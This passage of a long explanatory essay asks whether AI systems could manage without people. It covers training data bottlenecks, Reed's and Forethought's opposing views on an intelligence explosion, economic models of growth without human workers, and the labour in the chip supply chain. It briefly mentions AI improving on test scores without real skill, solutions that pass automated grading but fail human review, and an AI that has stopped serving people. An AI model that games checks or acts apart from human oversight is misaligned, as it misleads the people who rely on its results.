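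Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did compare models with people, but on different tasks. They gave 102 people and 22 models standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a fork. The models' answers were individually at least as original as people's, but were much more similar to one another, even when the comparison included only one model per developer. Telling the models to be more creative narrowed this gap slightly. *IDEAFix* (2026) likewise found that better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but that different models' ideas remained similar.

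People therefore supply a variety of opinion and error that current models don't. But much of that variety is already in existing human data. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model's code was less varied than the code it had learned from, and that models trained on human ratings produced even less varied code. If training removes the variety, a better training method might restore it without new human data. Until then, having models check one another's work is a poor substitute for an independent test.

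### Learning without human examples

Some systems get that test from a game. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, a method called *self-play*. It began with random moves. A neural network suggested moves for each position, and a search program tried out sequences of those moves to see where they led. The search usually found a better move than the network had suggested, so the network was trained to imitate the search and to predict who would win. As the network improved, it made later searches better too. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours, using thousands of specialised chips.

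The game-playing system learned without any records of human games, though people wrote the rules it started with and designed its learning method. It didn't need those records because the rules determine who has won.

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks extends this to mathematics and programming, where software can mark an answer right or wrong. Here the starting point matters more, because the model has to succeed occasionally before there is any success to reinforce. If it solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

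$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 73 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. If its chance is one in a million, all 64 tries will almost certainly fail and it will learn nothing. Models usually get from the second situation to the first through pretraining on human text.

People still had to supply the problems. Absolute Zero, a method that Zhao and colleagues presented in 2025, removed that step too. A single language model both sets the problems and solves them. It writes a short program and an input, and ordinary software runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two. Its reward for setting a problem is highest when it solves the problem rarely but at least once, which keeps the problems near the edge of its ability. If it solves a problem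 in two attempts out of eight, the reward for setting it is 0.75, and if it solves all eight or none, the reward is zero.

Zhao and colleagues report that the resulting model did better overall on coding and mathematics tests than comparable models that had practised on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems. But it began as Qwen2.5, a model that Alibaba had pretrained on a huge amount of largely human text, so "zero" refers only to the last stage of training.

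| Method | What corrects the system | Human-made material at the start |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The result of each game | Rules and learning method |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | Known answers and software tests | Pretraining text, problems and tests |
| Absolute Zero | The output of a program the model wrote | Pretraining text and a programming language |

None of these methods would need new human data, since the rules of Go and the behaviour of a programming language would stay the same without people. The methods work because something outside the model determines what is correct. Without that, progress tends to stop quickly. The review *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models which revise their own text by their own judgement usually stop improving after a few rounds, and can reinforce their own mistakes.

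### The Goodhart Singularity

Most work has no program to mark the answers. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that, for this reason, AI systems confined to a data centre would not become good at everything, even if they had fully automated AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Systems whose only feedback was test scores would get better at tests, and would seem to be approaching superintelligence when they weren't.

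He argues first that AI systems seem to get good at what they have practised, and that companies often have to build the practice material one skill at a time. He cites a supplier, Mechanize, whose engineers each spend about a week building an exercise around a single failure they have seen in a leading model.

AI has plenty of code to practise on when learning to program, but for most other jobs people leave behind writing about the work instead of the work itself. Reed compares learning from such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He gives the example of the card game Dominion, for which players have written a lot of strategy advice. Claude can produce similar advice but isn't very good at winning the game. In his words, "There is no Github for closing a Series B", meaning that no public archive records how founders persuade investors, step by step.

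One reply is that AI could become more *sample efficient*, meaning it could learn a skill from less data. Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 model, on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 220 million, so Llama 3 needed around 50,000 times as many words. Reed is not convinced that developers can improve this ratio dramatically, because he thinks past efficiency gains came largely from better data, not better algorithms. He adds that even a huge improvement would not help where the relevant data don't exist.

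He also does not think that AI systems could simulate what was missing, because they would have no way to tell whether a simulation was teaching the right thing. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test, even though programming is the field where automatic grading works best. He argues that the data for skills that involve a market do not even exist until somebody offers customers the product, because what they will pay for depends on choices they have not yet made.

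Reed also considers an AI that left the data centre knowing little but able to learn anything within moments. He doubts that its builders could develop it without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

### Forethought's reply

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Forethought expects that AI could improve its own software faster and faster inside data centres, and that a lack of data would slow this but not stop it.

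The reply depends on distinguishing a trained model from the method used to train it. A network that has learned only chess can't play Go, but the method behind AlphaZero can learn either game. Engineers developed the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Humans evolved their capacity to learn on the savanna and later used it to develop string theory. AI researchers could therefore develop learning methods on some digital tasks, test them on very different digital tasks and a few real-world ones, and keep the method that transfers best.

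Forethought does expect two slowdowns, one of them at what it calls the *human-quality ceiling*, the level of the best training data that companies can easily get from experts or from things people have built. Below the ceiling, companies can improve the data by finding and copying existing skill, for example by paying former investment bankers to build financial models. Above it, AI would have to produce better examples than any it had seen, by thinking for longer or by setting itself harder tasks than real software provides. AlphaZero's search did this for chess, but Forethought thinks it will be harder elsewhere. It adds that data in many fields has already come close to the ceiling, and that if progress in those fields has not slowed, the effect may be small.

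The other slowdown, a *paradigm tax*, comes from having few examples of a new technique. AI systems understand the Transformer well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a few AI-written papers won't be enough because AI needs many examples to learn. AI systems could write those examples themselves, but that takes time and computing power. So AI might match human researchers on the techniques it inherited and then fall behind them on the ones it invented. This slowdown lasts until AI can learn from as few examples as a person.

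Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the process take more than twice as long. That is a judgement, with no detailed model behind it. Its reason for expecting progress to keep accelerating is that the handicap should be about the same at every step. Suppose that successive doublings of AI efficiency would otherwise take 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months:

| Effect of missing data | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
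|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 18 months | 13.5 | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| The handicap itself grows 1.5 times per step | 18 months | 20.3 | 22.8 | 25.6 |

If the handicap stays constant, each step still takes less time than the last, but if it grows, progress slows down. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, mainly that every new technique starts without a library. But later techniques might be stranger and need larger libraries, and no experiment has tested this.

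### Three hundred years of experience

After this period of rapid improvement, AI would still have to learn the particulars of thousands of jobs. Forethought thinks that could be quick. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras on their heads for four months, they would produce

$$1{,}000 \times \tfrac{4}{12} \approx 333 \text{ years}$$

of recorded work, which Forethought rounds to 300. For a learner as efficient as a person, this is plenty, since it equals about a hundred apprenticeships of three years each. It would be far too little for a learner that needed millions of examples of each task. The calculation therefore stands or falls with sample efficiency. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people in this respect, and puts more hope in models that learn on the job, in synthetic examples based on real ones, and in entirely new methods.

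It also assumes that people cooperate. Firms may refuse to hand over the records that give them an advantage, and workers may not want to train their replacements. Reed thinks that holders of such data have more bargaining power than they realise. Forethought replies that an AI company could pay a firm more than its data are worth to it, or promise to use them only for that firm. Once one firm in a competitive industry agreed, the others would find it hard to refuse. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in such industries within a year.

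The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Forethought's plan includes cameras on real workers, and Reed does not claim that superintelligence is impossible. They disagree about how much contact with the world AI would need, and how early. Forethought is right that a poor record of generalisation by trained models is weak evidence about learning methods. But its examples are weaker than they look, because chess and Go are both board games with exact rules. Its other example, the human brain, evolved through hundreds of millions of years of testing brains on the physical world, which is the kind of practice that Reed says an isolated AI would lack.

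Even if Reed is right, he has shown only that AI needs feedback from the physical world, which may not require people. A robot that drills in the wrong place finds no ore, and a chip factory that gets a step wrong produces chips that don't work. Both would get this feedback without humans. Reed's argument from markets depends on buyers, but the buyers could be other machines, as in an economy of steel firms and robot firms. He accepts that AI companies could rebuild parts of the economy themselves to get the data, though he expects this to be slow and expensive.

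### What AI could store

AI systems could keep a copy of some of what people supply, but the rest lasts only as long as people go on producing it.

| What people supply | Stock or flow |
|---|---|
| Text and code they have already written | Stock |
| Rules, tests and checking software | Stock |
| Skills they can demonstrate | Stock, once somebody records them |
| Judgements about whether new work is good | Flow, until AI can judge as well |
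| What they want, buy and find funny | Flow |

AI developers can run short of human data even though training a model on a text does not use it up. A model gains less from each new pass over the same text, and companies that have already collected most of the public text have little more of it to collect.

It is harder to say whether AI will keep needing human judgement about quality. Today people catch the loopholes in automatic tests and recognise which research results matter. If AI systems learned to do this as reliably, from past examples and from seeing what worked, they would no longer need people for it. Their errors are similar, which suggests that they are not close to this point, because no model will catch a mistake that they all make. Physical results could expose some of these mistakes, but getting them is slow and expensive.

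Preferences are the clearest example of human data that goes out of date. If a model predicted people's tastes perfectly today, and a tenth of its remaining correct predictions became wrong each year, fewer than half would still be right after seven years. An AI that served people would therefore have to keep asking them what they want, but one that had stopped serving people would not need to.

For that second AI, the human signals that mattered would all be stocks, and the most vulnerable would be the skills that nobody had recorded. If everyone vanished tomorrow, the text would last as long as the servers did, but the know-how of machinists and chip engineers would be lost. AI systems would have to rediscover it by trial and error while the machines they depended on wore out. If cameras had first recorded every workshop for four months, the systems might have most of that know-how on file.

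## Whether an economy can grow without human workers

AI systems might learn to do every job from recordings made in every workshop. Companies would still have to decide which jobs to give them, and an AI that does one job better than any person may be more valuable doing another. Some economists therefore argue that people would always find work. That would make human labour useful, but not necessary for growth. Other economists argue that growth will depend on people for as long as machines do some essential jobs badly.

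### The doctor and the engineer

The economics writer Noah Smith makes a much-discussed case for lasting human jobs in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), which he republished with clarifications on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026. He assumes that AI will become better than people at everything, but that *compute*, the computing capacity for training and running AI systems, will stay limited. Compute used for one job cannot be used for another at the same time.

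In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by acting as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Suppose that she would produce only $100 as an engineer:

| Who does what | AI | Human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sees the patient, human does the engineering | $1,000 | $100 | $1,100 |
| AI does the engineering, human sees the patient | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

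The second arrangement produces twice as much, even though the AI is five times as good a doctor as she is. For each dollar of medicine, she gives up 50 cents of engineering and the AI gives up two dollars. Economists say she has a *comparative advantage* in medicine.

Smith doesn't think a huge supply of compute would change this. As AI produced more, society would get richer and spend more on whatever AI did best, which would make AI more expensive to use for anything else. People that rich might happily pay $2,000 to see a human doctor.

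Smith says only that this is possible. It requires a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people. Compute is one, because human brains don't use any, but people do need energy. If energy were the only limit on AI, AI's owners might outbid everyone else for fuel and food. Smith thinks chips will probably stay scarce for other reasons, and cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. He still favours legal limits on how much land and energy data centres can use, to guard against the danger.

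Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but city land and the time of stable hands became more valuable in other uses than in keeping horses. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) concludes from this that comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain by trading, but not how they will divide the gain or whether one side's share will shrink.

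Suppose compute became so plentiful that it was worth using for medicine too, and an hour with an AI doctor cost $50. An hour with a human doctor who achieved a fifth as much would then be worth about $10, even though she would still have a comparative advantage in medicine. Smith's optimism about wages therefore depends on compute staying expensive.

### Weak links

The other argument starts from work that machines do badly. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggest that "what is essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth. They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slowly improving ones grow.

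Charles Jones has since developed this into a theory of *weak links*. His example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) is that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine the economy's tasks like this:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

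Here $Y$ is total output, $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ done, and $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is below 1, every task is essential. With two tasks and a $\sigma$ of 0.5, for example, ten units of each task give an output of 5. Increasing the first task without limit while the second stays at ten units would raise output only to 10. Without any of the second task, output would be zero.

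If machines became infinitely good at work that accounts for a share $s$ of all costs, output would be multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

When $\sigma$ is 0.5, this is Amdahl's law with an infinite speed-up. Jones and Tonetti think the true value is lower, and mostly use 0.3:

| Work that machines do infinitely well | Share of costs | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
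| Software | 2% | 1.01 times as much |
| All work that people could do at a computer | 33% | 1.2 times |
| Everything except a last 5% | 95% | 3.6 times |
| Everything | 100% | No limit |

The table somewhat understates the gains, because it leaves out what programmers and office workers would produce if they moved to other jobs. But the contrast between the last two rows would remain. In the long run, nearly everything depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks:

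| Essential tasks that only people can do | Labour's share of income in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Some, forever | Nearly 100% | Falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks |
| Ever fewer, but never none | Roughly 64% | Speeds up, by an amount that depends on the details |
| None after a certain date | Zero | Explodes |

In the top row, machines are so plentiful that their work costs almost nothing, and people collect nearly all the income because they do the only scarce work. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some tasks, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building, will probably require people for at least several decades.

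Their simulations mostly show how slow the change could be. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, income per person in 2060 would be only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improved as quickly as computers have, growth would be close to 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. These figures are preliminary and depend partly on ChatGPT's estimates of when machines took over each task. Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner than Jones does, so *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

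Weak links are therefore a good reason to expect people to stay necessary for longer than AI's test scores suggest. They would make people permanently necessary only if machines could never do some essential task, and that claim is not part of the theory.

### Restrepo's two premises

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines what happens if there is no such task. His model begins with an equation for how much of each kind of work gets done:

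$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

Here $\omega$ is a kind of work, $L$ is the number of people doing it, $Q$ is the compute assigned to it, and $\alpha$ is the compute needed to replace one person. If replacing a plumber takes 50 units of compute, then 10 plumbers and 500 units of compute do as much work as 20 plumbers.

His first premise is that $\alpha$ eventually becomes a finite number for every kind of work. He calls this AGI, meaning that people know how to do any job with enough compute, even if the amount is too large to be practical. For physical jobs, the computers control machines, and $Q$ stands for energy as well as compute. The model doesn't include the machines' supply chain.

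Restrepo applies the premise to social work too. He accepts that an AI therapist might lack a human touch, but thinks enough compute could make up for it. The AI could imitate the best therapists, know the patient perfectly and be available at any hour. If this took an enormous amount of compute, $\alpha$ would be very large but still finite.

The second premise is that total compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit over time. He estimates that the world's computers can now do about $10^{21}$ operations per second, and cites an estimate that this could eventually reach $10^{54}$.

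### Bottleneck and supplementary work

The model classifies work by what would happen to growth if the amount of that work never increased. *Bottleneck work* must expand for output to keep growing, or else the value of an extra unit rises without limit. *Supplementary work* can stay fixed while the economy grows without limit, and its value stays bounded.

Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, making decisions, advancing science, and feeding and sheltering people. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps that of academic economists. Supplementary work can be valuable, and people might be sorry to have less of it, but a shortage would not stop growth. He stresses that these examples are only illustrations, because the division depends on what people will want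 and what problems they will face.

His main result is that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. To see why, suppose an economy has two bottlenecks, energy and repairs, and each unit of output takes one unit of work in each. Replacing a person takes 1 unit of compute in energy and 4 units in repairs. There are 100 people, and each can do one unit of either job.

People have a comparative advantage in repairs, so it seems natural to leave all the repairs to them and all the energy work to AI. But 100 people can do only 100 units of repairs, so output would never exceed 100, however much compute there was. Any further compute would be wasted on energy that nobody could use. The economy does better if AI takes on some repairs too:

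| Compute | Output if AI does only energy work | Output if AI does both | People's contribution to that output | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 280 | 80 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2,080 | 80 | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 200,080 | 80 | 0.04% |

For instance, with 1,000 units of compute, people do 100 units of repairs, and AI does the other 180 units of repairs and all 280 units of energy work.

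Restrepo explains that this doesn't violate comparative advantage, because the principle never required both sides to specialise completely. In the economist David Ricardo's original example, two countries trade two goods, and at least one country specialises. If one country is much larger, it makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative prices. Here the large country is AI. People specialise in repairs, as the principle predicts, but they no longer do all of them. Smith's doctor could likewise keep her job while AI doctors saw most of the patients.

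### From multiplying to adding

Once AI does both jobs, each unit of output takes 5 units of compute. A person doing repairs saves 4 units, so total output is

$$Y = \tfrac{1}{5}\,(Q + 4 \times 100)$$

Restrepo proves that output takes this form for a very wide range of economies. If all work is a bottleneck, then in the long run

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s \text{CEU}(s)\,H(s)\right)$$

where $A$ is the output from one unit of compute and $H(s)$ is the number of people with skill $s$. $\text{CEU}(s)$ stands for compute-equivalent units, the compute it takes to replace one such person in whichever of their possible jobs is hardest for AI. If people also do some supplementary work that AI leaves alone, the equation gains an extra term for it. That term is always smaller than what the compute needed to replace those people would produce.

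Before AGI, labour and machines typically multiply each other's contribution, so an economy without workers produces nothing. In the long run of Restrepo's model, their contributions are added together, so removing the workers removes only their own part. If all 100 people stopped working when there were 1,000 units of compute, output would fall from 280 to 200. This 29 per cent loss equals labour's share of income.

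On Cotra's scale, this economy reaches adequacy as soon as AI can do both jobs. It reaches parity at 250 units of compute, when machines alone can produce 50 units of output, as much as people alone could. It never reaches supremacy, because workers don't hinder production and each one always adds a little output. In Restrepo's model, which he sums up as "we would not be missed", human workers stop being necessary but always remain useful, though less and less so relative to everything else.

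### Why wages stay positive but limited

A worker in this economy earns the value of the compute she saves. Each repair worker saves 4 units, which would produce 0.8 units of output, so she earns 0.8. Employers will not pay more, because AI could do the work for that price, or less, because competing employers would hire her away. Before AI, the 100 people could make 50 units of output, or 0.5 each, so wages have risen by 60 per cent. Wages then stay at 0.8, even if compute grows from a thousand units to a trillion.

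Wages in supplementary jobs have the same ceiling. If replacing a portrait painter takes 10 units of compute, and that compute costs 2 units of output, she can never earn more than 2 units, because at any higher wage it would be cheaper to run an AI painter.

Smith and Restrepo agree that people would still have paid work, but they disagree about the price of compute. Smith expects the price to keep rising as society gets richer. In Restrepo's basic model, it settles at a constant level because doubling all the compute and all the people always doubles output, and an extra unit of compute is worth no more as an already rich economy gets richer.

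Smith's view does better in Restrepo's extension of the model, in which AI also does scientific research. Better technology then makes every unit of compute more productive, and output grows at the rate

$$g_Y = g_Q\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

where $g_Q$ is the growth rate of compute and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grew by 20 per cent a year and $\beta$ were 3, technology would improve by 6.7 per cent a year and output would grow by 26.7 per cent. The same equations imply that wages would rise with technology, also by 6.7 per cent. Workers would get steadily richer, but their share of the economy would still shrink towards zero.

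### How quickly labour's share could fall

Labour's share of income can be no larger than people's share of the economy's total compute, if each person counts as the amount of compute that could replace them:

$$\text{maximum share} = \frac{\sum_s \text{CEU}(s)\,H(s)}{Q + \sum_s \text{CEU}(s)\,H(s)}$$

Restrepo roughly gauges the scale of human computation from estimates that a brain performs between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$ operations per second. At the lower figure, 8 billion people together perform $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations per second.

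Trammell and Korinek (2023) give a more recent figure for machines in the updated version of their review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They put Nvidia's stock of AI chips in early 2026 at the equivalent of about 10 million brains, using a lower estimate of $10^{15}$ operations per second for each brain. The total was about $10^{22}$ operations per second, and the stock had doubled roughly every ten months for six years.

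| Machine compute (operations per second) | Human share of total compute |
|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ (Restrepo's current figure) | Over 99.99% |
| $10^{22}$ (Nvidia's chips in early 2026) | About 99.99% |
| $8 \times 10^{25}$ | 50% |
| $10^{30}$ | 0.008% |

If the stock kept doubling every ten months, machines would match people after 13 doublings, or about 11 years, and reach $10^{30}$ after about 22 years. They would match people after about 8 years if the estimate for the brain were $10^{15}$, and after about 16 if it were $10^{18}$, so a thousandfold error in that estimate changes the date by only about eight years.

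These are not wage forecasts, because the formula applies only once AI can do every bottleneck job, and labour still receives around two thirds of income today. Replacing a worker may also take far more or less compute than her brain uses. A calculator needs far less to do long division, while an AI plumber might need far more.

### Work that people want a person to do

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute could replace people in every job. Their example is sport, where human struggle and achievement are part of what spectators pay for. If no amount of compute could replace human athletes, $\alpha$ is infinite and Restrepo's first premise is false.

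Thompson and colleagues show that output can grow without limit even if AI doesn't do every job, as long as it can do enough of them. For example, the rest of the economy could still expand if the number of football matches stayed the same forever.

The objection is more serious for Restrepo's claim about labour's share. The ceiling on wages comes from the threat that AI will take over the work, so it doesn't apply to work that AI cannot take over. If people always spent a tenth of their income on human performers, carers and priests, those workers would receive a tenth of all income. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy like this, in which machines multiply without human help but labour keeps a constant share of what consumers spend. They put it aside because it requires an exact balance. Labour's share would fall to zero if machines could replace labour in consumer goods a little more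 easily, and the growth of consumption would again depend on labour if replacing it were a little harder.

It is hard to predict whether people would still want humans to provide some services. Korinek lists therapy, childcare, sport, the arts and religion as services in which they may. But he expects that choosing a human would mean giving up more and more quality as AI improved, so demand for many of these services may decline. Restrepo asks whether parents would refuse superhuman medical care for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. Most probably wouldn't, but that is weak evidence of whether they would watch robots play football.

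Thompson and colleagues add that people may want to work for its own sake, as a way to create or learn. This could keep many people busy, but it wouldn't give anyone else a reason to pay them.

### Scarce materials

The model also assumes that only compute and labour are scarce. Thompson and colleagues object that a shortage of materials that no amount of work can create, such as rare-earth minerals, may limit growth.

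Trammell and Korinek give several reasons not to expect a hard limit on growth soon. Less than 5 per cent of income goes to natural resources, and that share isn't clearly rising. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. Rare-earth metals occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so anyone with enough energy can go on extracting them.

Scarce resources could still slow growth a good deal. In one version of their model, the long-run growth rate is

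$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{1 - \bar\alpha}$$

where $g_A$ is the rate of technological progress and $\bar\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to things the economy can produce more of. If machines cannot replace labour, this share is about 33 per cent, so technology that improves by 1 per cent a year gives growth of 1.5 per cent. If they can, and only land and resources stay fixed, the share rises to 95 per cent and growth to 20 per cent. But if nothing can make up for a scarce resource, growth eventually stops, and nearly all income goes to the resource's owners.

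### Where the compute comes from

Restrepo assumes that compute will keep growing, without modelling how. Thompson and colleagues point out that much of the past growth came from better chips, and that improvement has slowed sharply for ordinary processors. Their performance rose by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. The specialised chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits.

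If chips stopped getting cheaper, more compute would cost proportionally more money. An automated economy could still grow by spending its output on more chips, but as in the steel and robot economy, each unit of compute would have to produce more than it cost to replace. Thompson and colleagues think compute might not meet that condition, at least for a long time, because many tasks now cost far more with AI than with people. The supply of compute could then level off, and labour's share would stop falling well before it neared zero.

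They therefore think the transition may matter more than Restrepo's long run. He describes two possible transitions. If compute is the main limit, AI takes over work gradually and workers have time to move to other jobs. If the main limit is knowing how to automate a job, wages can jump or fall abruptly. Workers whose skills AI cannot yet copy may earn a large premium, which disappears as soon as AI can do the last of their tasks.

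### Growth without workers is not growth without people

Thompson and colleagues also criticise the assumption that doubling the compute and the workforce doubles output. Restrepo's equation combines two steps, from work to goods and from goods to consumers' satisfaction. Factories might double their production, but people with twice as many goods need not be twice as satisfied. They may already have enough of some things, and no amount of compute could give everyone the things people want mainly because few can have them, such as the best view in the city.

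The model measures output by what human consumers value, so growth means that people are getting more of what they want. The consumers remain in the model even when the workers stop working. If the consumers vanished too, output in this sense would be zero, however many data centres were running. The list of bottlenecks would also change, since one of Restrepo's examples is feeding and sheltering people.

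The model shows how an economy could grow without human labour, but not how one could exist without humans. Its arithmetic would still work if the final product were more chips, but then something other than a human consumer would have to want or order them.

### A wage too low to live on

In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage depends on what it would cost to have a machine do her job, and that cost isn't tied to the price of food. If AI could do a clerk's work for 50 cents a day, the clerk could earn 50 cents a day, which is above zero but not enough to live on.

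Korinek compares growth in the number of machines with most of human history before the Industrial Revolution, when populations tended to grow until an extra worker could barely produce enough to survive. Machines could similarly multiply until an extra one barely covered its running costs, which could be far less than a person needs.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would not have to accept less in total than they used to earn, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Some of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce everything as people did before. He acknowledges that the argument fails if other inputs are scarce, because the people in the zone would have to compete for them with the AI economy. They would need land, for example, to grow food.

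Land can make a large difference even when it accounts for a small part of production. Suppose that machines and people are interchangeable and that land receives 5 per cent of income, as in Trammell and Korinek's example:

$$Y = (M + L)^{0.95}\;T^{0.05}$$

Here $M$ is the number of machines, $L$ is the number of workers and $T$ is the amount of land. With the number of workers, the land and the technology fixed, adding machines has these effects:

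| Total workforce, including machines | Wage in ordinary goods | Rent of a field | Land a day's wage can rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 times larger | 0.71 | 708 | 1/1,000 |
| 1,000,000 times larger | 0.50 | 501,000 | 1/1,000,000 |

If the workforce grew to a thousand times its original size, a day's wage would buy 29 per cent fewer ordinary goods, which most people in rich countries would survive. But it would rent only a thousandth as much land, so anyone who depended on a rented field would go hungry. Better technology could raise wages again, and greenhouses could grow more food on less land. Restrepo also expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

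How people fared would depend heavily on what they owned. A farmer who owned their field would become extremely rich from the rent, while a tenant next door with the same skills could not afford to stay. Restrepo notes that wages and land rents together would still rise, but people who receive none of the rent would not necessarily gain.

Everyone else would need a share of what the machines produced. Korinek argues that a small share would be enough, and this holds in the economy of energy and repairs. With a million units of compute, a 0.1 per cent tax on the machines' output would give each of the 100 people 2 units, two and a half times their wage. However, Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies might turn their wealth into overwhelming political power. Such owners could probably block even a 0.1 per cent tax.

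## How much human labour the machines' physical supply chain needs

Restrepo's model assumes that compute will grow. In practice, compute depends on chips that wear out, and replacing them takes mines, chemical plants, factories and power stations, all of which still employ people. AI systems could manage without people only if machines took over their work.

### From quartz to a running chip

An AI chip begins as quartz, a common mineral that contains silicon and oxygen. Producers heat it with carbon in an electric furnace to remove the oxygen, then chemically purify the silicon until almost nothing else is left. Another manufacturer melts the pure silicon in a crucible, slowly pulls out a single large crystal and saws it into thin discs called wafers. Most of the purest natural quartz is used to make the crucibles.

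At the chip factory, or fab, lithography machines project a pattern of light onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern into the surface or add new material. This cycle repeats dozens of times to build up the layers of the circuit. A packaging plant cuts the wafer into separate chips, mounts each one beside its memory and tests it. The chip then goes to a data centre, where it needs electricity and cooling for as long as it runs.

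Machines already do much of the work at every stage:

| Stage | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Drill, dig, crush and haul | Find the deposits, plan the blasting, drive many of the vehicles, replace worn parts |
| Silicon and wafers | Heat, purify, pull crystals, saw | Load furnaces, change crucibles, maintain the chemical plant |
| Lithography and etching | Carry and process the wafers | Repair machines, trace the causes of defects, adjust settings |
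| Packaging and testing | Cut, place, bond and test | Bring materials, set up machines for new products, investigate failures |
| Data centre | Run and monitor the computers | Put up the building, lay cables, replace and restart equipment |
| Power | Generate electricity and follow demand | Answer alarms, deliver fuel, repair lines |

The crew on duty can be very small. Microsoft's data centre in Sydney had a night team of three when its chillers failed, but they had work that no machine in the building could do. Cotra mentions almost fully automated factories that still employ someone to pick things up and put them down. A factory that runs all night with nobody on the floor may also depend on people to deliver its materials in the morning.

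Counting the staff at each stage would also miss most of the people involved. A lithography machine contains lasers and vacuum pumps, the pumps contain bearings, and the lorry that delivers the bearings needs tyres. Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's debate for the magazine Asterisk in 2026, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. Cotra would like somebody to replace the guess with a detailed map of the whole chain.

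### Why 95 per cent of the parts is not enough

Engineers asked decades ago whether machines could take over a whole supply chain like this. In 1980 a NASA study group designed a factory for the Moon that would build copies of itself from lunar soil with no people on site. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) explains what the group thought such a factory would require. The central idea is *closure*, which means that a productive system makes every input it needs.

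To check a design for closure, an engineer takes every machine in it to pieces and asks whether the factory could make each part. If it can't make a certain gear, the engineer adds a gear-cutting machine, but that machine has parts of its own, and some of those may be new too. Suppose that the original design has $N$ kinds of part and that each kind requires, on average, $r$ further kinds. The complete factory then needs

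$$N(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{N}{1-r}$$

kinds of part, as long as $r$ is below 1. A design with 1,000 kinds grows to 2,000 if $r$ is 0.5 and to 10,000 if it is 0.9. If $r$ is 1 or more, the list never ends. The factory also has to make enough of each part, and make it fast enough.

NASA's group concluded that complete closure was possible in principle, since the world's factories together already make all the machines they use. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add the example of Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which turned the company's own ore, coal and rubber into finished cars and made nearly every part itself. But people worked at River Rouge, and Freitas and Merkle count a system as self-replicating even if humans control it. Their examples therefore show that a complete set of machines can exist, but not that it could run by itself.

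Earlier studies of manufacturing in space found that 90 to 96 per cent closure was achievable. Engineers call the remaining 4 to 10 per cent *vitamin parts*, by analogy with vitamin C, which the human body needs in small amounts but cannot make. Typical examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

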